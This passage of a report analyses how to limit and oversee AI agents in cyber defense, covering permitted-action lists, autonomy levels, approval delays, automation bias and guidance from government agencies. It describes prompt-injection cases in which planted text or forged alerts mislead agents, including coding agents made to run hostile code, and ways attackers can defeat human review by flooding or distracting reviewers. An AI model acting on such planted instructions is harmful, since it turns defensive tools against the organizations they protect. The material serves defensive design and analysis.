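None of these limits prevents an attacker from misusing a permitted action. For example, an attacker could trick an agent that can only block addresses into cutting off a company's payment provider. Companies should therefore consider the worst use of each action, not just the intended one, when deciding what to permit. Blocking a single connection for an hour may be acceptable even if attackers can sometimes trigger it, while deleting files probably isn't.

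Most of the limits work by making the agent do nothing, which can also be harmful. Each of the four format failures in the PocketAgents trials prevented any wrong action but let the attacker steal files. The software could ask the model to correct its report, which might take only seconds. Barbieri and colleagues don't let the software use an earlier report from the same investigation instead, because the agent may have changed its conclusion since then.

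Limiting an AI agent's actions also removes some of the flexibility that made it attractive. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their closed list favors containment over repairs such as patching. With so few actions, the agent becomes more like a playbook, although it can still use judgment in choosing among them, as GPT-5.2 did when it picked out the malware's port.

Some limits slow an agent more than others. Checking an action against a list should take almost no time. Koutidis and colleagues also tested a filter that uses a language model to screen for prompt injection. It raised the share of injections detected from 25 to 94.5 percent, but the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A faster version took 0.18 seconds but caught only 58 percent.

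Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, measured how much capping a defender's actions can weaken its protection. Silva trained defenders for CAGE 4 with budgets of 50 restores per episode, 10 restores without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 changes to traffic rules. Training penalized defenders for these actions, and the penalty grew when they went over budget. Once a budget ran out, the software blocked further actions of that kind.

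| Defender | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore budget | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| MAPPO-GAT, no budgets | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT, the same design with budgets | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| ACD³-GAT, a more complex design with budgets | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

The budgets eliminated nearly all of the excess restores, but both defenders that had them scored worse than no defense at all, so a company would have little reason to install either. Silva argues that a defender that breaks its budget in every episode isn't fit for use, however well it scores. This is a fair objection to the defender without budgets.

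The penalties or the other budgets probably limited C-MAPPO-GAT more than the restore budget did, since it used less than a third of its allowed restores. Even without budgets, Silva's defenders were far weaker than the best ones in CAGE 4. H-MARL Expert, one of those stronger defenders, averaged few enough restores to fit within a budget of 50. A cap reduces performance much less when an agent chooses its targets well than when it relies on constantly restoring machines.

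## How much a defensive agent should decide without a person

A company that lists the actions its agent may take still has to decide which ones need a person's approval. It could let the agent block addresses freely but require approval before the agent isolates a server. Waiting for approval may make the agent too slow to stop an attack, but without that check it may carry out an action that an attacker tricked it into choosing.

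### Five levels of authority

| Level | What the agent does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Describes what it has found | Nothing happens |
| Recommend | Proposes an action for a person to carry out | Nothing happens |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees | Nothing happens |
| Act unless stopped | Announces an action, waits a set time and then carries it out unless a person objects | The action goes ahead |
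| Act alone | Acts and tells people afterwards | The action has already happened |

A defensive agent can have a different level of autonomy for each action. Even the lowest level carries some risk, because an attacker can plant text that changes what the agent reports.

An agent that only recommends actions leaves more work to the person than one that acts after approval. Someone who has to isolate a server by hand will probably look at the server first. Approving the same action with a click can take seconds, which saves time but gives the person less chance to notice a mistake.

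When nobody answers, for example at three in the morning, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while one that acts unless stopped goes ahead. An attacker can exploit either design by distracting the staff with other alerts. The distraction can keep them from approving a needed defensive action, or from stopping a harmful one that the attacker has tricked the agent into. Which design is better depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm.

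### Three actions at each level

A defensive agent might be able to block one outside address for an hour, isolate a hospital server, or roll back a production database (replace the live data with an earlier saved copy).

| Level | Block an address for an hour | Isolate a hospital server | Roll back a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Often too late | Malware may spread while staff choose a response | Safe, but staff must find the right copy |
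| Recommend | Often too late | Staff can consult the ward first, but slowly | Suitable |
| Act after approval | Many requests for little benefit | Suitable if someone is always available | Suitable if the approver can see what would be lost |
| Act unless stopped | The wait achieves little | Reasonable if patient care doesn't depend on the server | A missed message could erase a day's records |
| Act alone | Suitable, with some exempt addresses | Dangerous if patient care depends on the server | Unacceptable |

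The block ends by itself and usually affects few people. It can still do real harm if the address belongs to a payment provider, or if thousands of customers share it, so the company should exempt addresses like these.

A hospital server that holds patient records is easy to reconnect after an agent isolates it, but the harm may be permanent, because a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies might prescribe the wrong drug. Waiting for a person's approval can also be dangerous if ransomware is spreading from the server to the rest of the hospital. The hospital could let the agent block a single suspicious connection without approval but require approval to isolate the whole server. It could also give the agent more authority over a server that only stores old invoices.

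A rollback erases everything the database has recorded since the saved copy was made, such as orders and payments. Copying the current data first makes the rollback mostly reversible, although merging the two versions later can take a lot of work. A rollback is rarely urgent because the damage has usually happened already. If bad data is still coming in, staff can stop new entries while they investigate.

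### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

It might seem natural to give an agent more authority once it is right often enough. But how often is enough depends on the action. Suppose the agent must choose between acting at once and waiting for approval. Acting at once is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × c × H

Here p is the probability that the action is right, D is the damage an attacker does during the wait, H is the harm from a mistaken action, and c is the share of mistaken actions the reviewer would stop. The left side is the expected damage from waiting. The right side is the expected harm the reviewer would prevent, assuming the reviewer approves every correct action.

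With invented costs, and a reviewer who stops 80 percent of mistakes, the three actions need very different levels of accuracy:

| Action | Damage during the wait | Harm from a mistake | Acting at once is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | $2,000 | $500 | 17% |
| Isolate a hospital server | $100,000 | $3 million | 96% |
| Roll back a database | $1,000 | $2 million | 99.9% |

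Urgency raises D, while a wide or hard-to-reverse effect raises H. Improving the agent from 80 to 95 percent accuracy wouldn't change any of the three decisions. Putting a price on harm to patients is crude, but a higher price would only strengthen the case for waiting. By contrast, KEEP did well in CAGE 4 although most of its restores were unnecessary, because each one did little harm.

An agent's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how it will perform against someone trying to fool it. Suppose it is right about 95 percent of ordinary alerts, and an attacker adds an equal number of forged alerts that it always believes. Its accuracy across all the alerts falls to 47.5 percent, which still justifies a one-hour block but is far too low for the hospital server.

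### The case for letting agents act alone

In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remove threats at machine speed. Some attacks leave people very little time to respond. The thieves who robbed Binance emptied five wallets within four minutes. In the PocketAgents trials, blocking within 76 seconds contained an attack that otherwise spread to seven machines.

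The argument for letting a defensive agent act without approval is probably strongest for small organizations. A large company can pay analysts to work overnight, but a small one may have nobody awake to approve a response, and an agent that needs approval would then have to wait until morning.

Speed is a reason for autonomy only when a few minutes matter. It supports letting an agent block an address, but not roll back a database, which can usually wait. A fast agent will also act quickly for an attacker who deceives it.

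### The case against using agents at all

In July 2026 the research institute AI Now showed that attackers could make coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run hostile code on a user's machine when the user asked the agents to check untrusted software for security problems. AI Now advises organizations not to use AI agents in cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure.

AI Now's researchers argue that better training won't remove the problem, because it comes from the design of language models. They expect limiting an agent's autonomy to help but not solve it. They doubt that human oversight can solve the rest, because people under time pressure may approve whatever the agent proposes.

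David C has a similar view of language models but would restrict them rather than rule them out. The disagreement is mostly about how much risk remains after an organization restricts the agent. AI Now's experiment doesn't settle this, because it tested agents that could run code. An agent that can only block an address for an hour can't be made to run an attacker's program, as long as the software enforcing the limit works.

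AI Now also opposes using an agent that reads untrusted data if people rely on its output for decisions about security or safety. That would rule out even an agent that only writes reports and never runs code. The tests in which planted text made GPT-4o-mini's summaries misleading give this position some support. But human analysts also read logs that attackers have written to, and attackers can abuse fixed rules such as account lockouts too. Justifying a complete ban would require evidence that agents do worse than the people and rules they would replace, and AI Now's experiment didn't compare them.

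The advice is most convincing for actions like isolating a hospital server, where an attacker who tricks the agent once could hurt people. It is least convincing for brief, narrow blocks, where going without an agent may do more harm than its occasional mistakes.

### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies mostly take a position between these two and recommend graded authority, where an agent has more freedom over some actions than others. Wong and Saade also favor a middle course. They propose voluntary guidelines for each sector on how people and agents should work together, so a hospital might follow different guidance from an online shop.

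In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), published joint guidance on AI agents. They say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that a person should approve any high-impact action in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also say that an agent should stop and ask when it is uncertain.

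The agencies also recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and how easily someone can reverse them. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. Otherwise, an attacker might convince the agent that an action is too minor to need approval.

The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agreement may add less protection than it seems to if the agents use the same model and read the same log, because text that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

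Other guidance from the same month gives AI a larger role in defense. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes AI running several response playbooks at once, at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions. It calls for human approval before destructive or irreversible changes such as a data rollback, which would cover the database example.

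Its advice on smaller actions is less clear. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", which would include blocking an address, since that changes the state of a firewall. But it also allows autonomous actions that are narrow, reversible and approved in advance. The two recommendations are compatible if a person can approve a whole category of action beforehand, such as one-hour blocks on addresses outside an exempt list. Isolating a server is harder to classify, since it is reversible but can have a high impact.

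In July the Australian Signals Directorate described AI agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and advised organizations to expand an agent's autonomy only as their confidence in it grows. This is sensible, but an agent that has made no serious mistakes for six months may not have faced anyone who tried to manipulate it. Its operators should therefore test it by trying to deceive it before they give it more authority.

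Guidance is stricter for operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment in places such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, advises operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved. One reason is safety, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Another is that the AI itself may be too slow for industrial equipment, which can have very strict timing requirements.

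CISA and its partners also want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. The same reasoning applies to the hospital server, even though it isn't industrial equipment, because a mistake can injure someone. The hospital needs a way to treat patients while the server is offline, whether an attacker or the agent caused the outage.

NIST, the US standards agency, is writing broader guidance on both the risks of AI systems and their use in defense. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft that was open for comment until January 30, 2026. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the draft emphasizes human oversight of actions that involve AI. The summary lists guardrails and approval by a person among the practical steps for organizations.

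The newest guidance from US agencies, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for dealing with agents that do something nobody asked for. These include monitoring agents for unexpected activity and checking that containment works before letting them resume. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, so it would seem to exclude an agent isolating a server because an attacker told it to. Many of the same practices would still help in that case.

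None of this guidance is legally binding. The international documents are recommendations, NIST and its partners call their ten practices voluntary, and KPMG (2026) describes the draft profile as a voluntary framework. A company may still be subject to laws such as the safety regulations for an industrial plant.

### How much time approval takes

Almost all the guidance relies on a person approving the most serious actions. Whether there is time for this depends on the attack. The agent in the espionage operation that Anthropic detected spent hours on a single flaw, and the attackers then needed two to ten minutes to approve the next step. A defender who took as long to approve a response could probably still interrupt an attack at that pace, but ten minutes would have been too long against the Binance thieves.

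The agent may also be slower than the person. Waiting five minutes for approval would make little difference to the agent that Gao and colleagues tested, which needed 20 minutes just to plan. The same delay matters much more for an agent that can decide in less than a second.

These comparisons assume that someone is ready to review each request as soon as it arrives. In practice requests may have to wait in a queue. Suppose one analyst needs five minutes on average for each request and can therefore handle 12 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times also vary randomly, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision:

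average time in hours = 1 / (12 − requests per hour)

If a person can review an average of 12 requests an hour and the agent sends six, the average delay is ten minutes. An attacker who causes five extra requests an hour can raise that delay to an hour. At 12 or more requests an hour, the queue keeps growing.

The company could hire more analysts or put urgent requests first. But sorting by urgency alone won't solve the problem, because an attacker can make false alerts look urgent. It is safer to let the agent take a narrow action immediately, such as blocking one connection, while the request for a larger action waits in the queue.

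### Whether people notice the agent's mistakes

Approval is only useful if the reviewer can recognize a bad request. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who approve many similar requests gradually stop examining them.

The Australian Signals Directorate lists overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI in defense. CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. AI Now considers the problem serious enough to discourage using even restricted agents in fast-paced work.

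None of these organizations measures how often reviewers approve a bad request, so the size of the effect on security staff is uncertain. The trials of defensive agents didn't measure this either. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test whether engineers would accept their agents' false diagnoses, and the people in the trial by Nyberg and colleagues defended the network themselves rather than approving a program's suggestions.

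An inattentive reviewer causes nearly as much delay as a careful one but prevents much less harm, so the degree of fatigue can determine whether review is worthwhile. In the hospital example, waiting for a reviewer who stops 80 percent of mistakes is worthwhile unless the agent is right more than 96 percent of the time. If fatigue reduces the share of mistakes stopped to 20 percent, the threshold falls to 86 percent, and an agent that is right 95 percent of the time would do better without the reviewer.

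Because the agent's mistakes would be just as harmful as before, that is a reason to improve the review or give the agent a less harmful action, rather than to let it isolate hospital servers alone.

A reviewer's mistakes are also correlated with the agent's. If an attacker's text misleads the agent and the reviewer sees only the agent's explanation, the text has in effect misled the reviewer too. A review is much more useful when the reviewer works from different evidence.

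### Better evidence and fewer requests

People who favor human approval can reply that these problems come from asking reviewers too often and showing them too little. An approval screen that reads "Server 14 is infected. Isolate?" encourages reviewers to approve quickly. A better one would show the original records behind the claim, mark any text an outsider could have written, and list the services that isolation would stop. It would also show how confident the agent is and how to undo the action.

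The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to show where the key parts of a response came from, and want operators to confirm critical facts with more than one source. In separate guidance on AI in cyber defence, the Directorate suggests that buyers ask vendors how their products discourage automation bias and communicate uncertainty. It also recommends looking for features that encourage staff to question the AI's advice.

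The model's own explanations deserve more caution. CISA and its partners encourage operators to explore tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but call it an open question whether the tools are good enough for industrial equipment. An explanation can also be persuasive but wrong, as the false diagnoses were. The original records are more reliable evidence, though an attacker may have written part of them too.

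Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue and delay. Suppose an agent wants to make 200 one-hour blocks and four server isolations a day. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take an analyst 17 hours. If the agent can make the blocks alone, reviewing the isolations takes 20 minutes, or two hours if the analyst spends half an hour on each. It is also easier for the analyst to take each request seriously when there are four a day instead of 204.

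When approval requests are rare, reviewers get little practice. CISA and its partners list keeping people trained as one benefit of human involvement, since those people may have to take over in an emergency. An organization could make up for the lack of practice with drills that include requests reviewers should reject. The results would also let it estimate c, the share of mistakes its reviewers stop, and help it decide whether approval is worth the delay.

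The choice of reviewer also matters. A security analyst may be able to tell whether a hospital server is infected without knowing which patients depend on it. Someone who understands the clinical consequences should help decide whether to isolate the server, or help decide in advance which servers the agent can isolate. Deciding in advance lets people think calmly and take more time than they could during an attack.

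### Who answers for a harmful action

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) says that the human defender should remain accountable for outcomes, even when AI supports the decision. In joint guidance, ASD and its partners tell organizations to define legal accountability in their policies and to clearly assign responsibility for an agent's errors. These recommendations don't establish who would be liable in court.

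Failures can also be hard to trace. The joint guidance describes a system in which several agents share a task, such as approving payments. When something goes wrong in that system, investigators struggle to find the cause because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are scattered. CISA (2026) mentions "accountability gaps" among the new risks in its announcement of the guidance.

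The division of responsibility between companies is unsettled too. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its November bulletin about the resulting report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as malfunctions, so it is relevant to an agent that an attacker has tricked.

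Until someone settles these questions, the person who clicked "approve" may take most of the blame. That would be unfair to an analyst who had two minutes, a misleading summary and dozens of other requests waiting. It might also encourage analysts to reject anything doubtful, including actions that would have stopped an attack. An organization that holds analysts accountable for approvals should give them enough time and evidence to make a real decision. It should also hold managers accountable for how much authority they give the agent.
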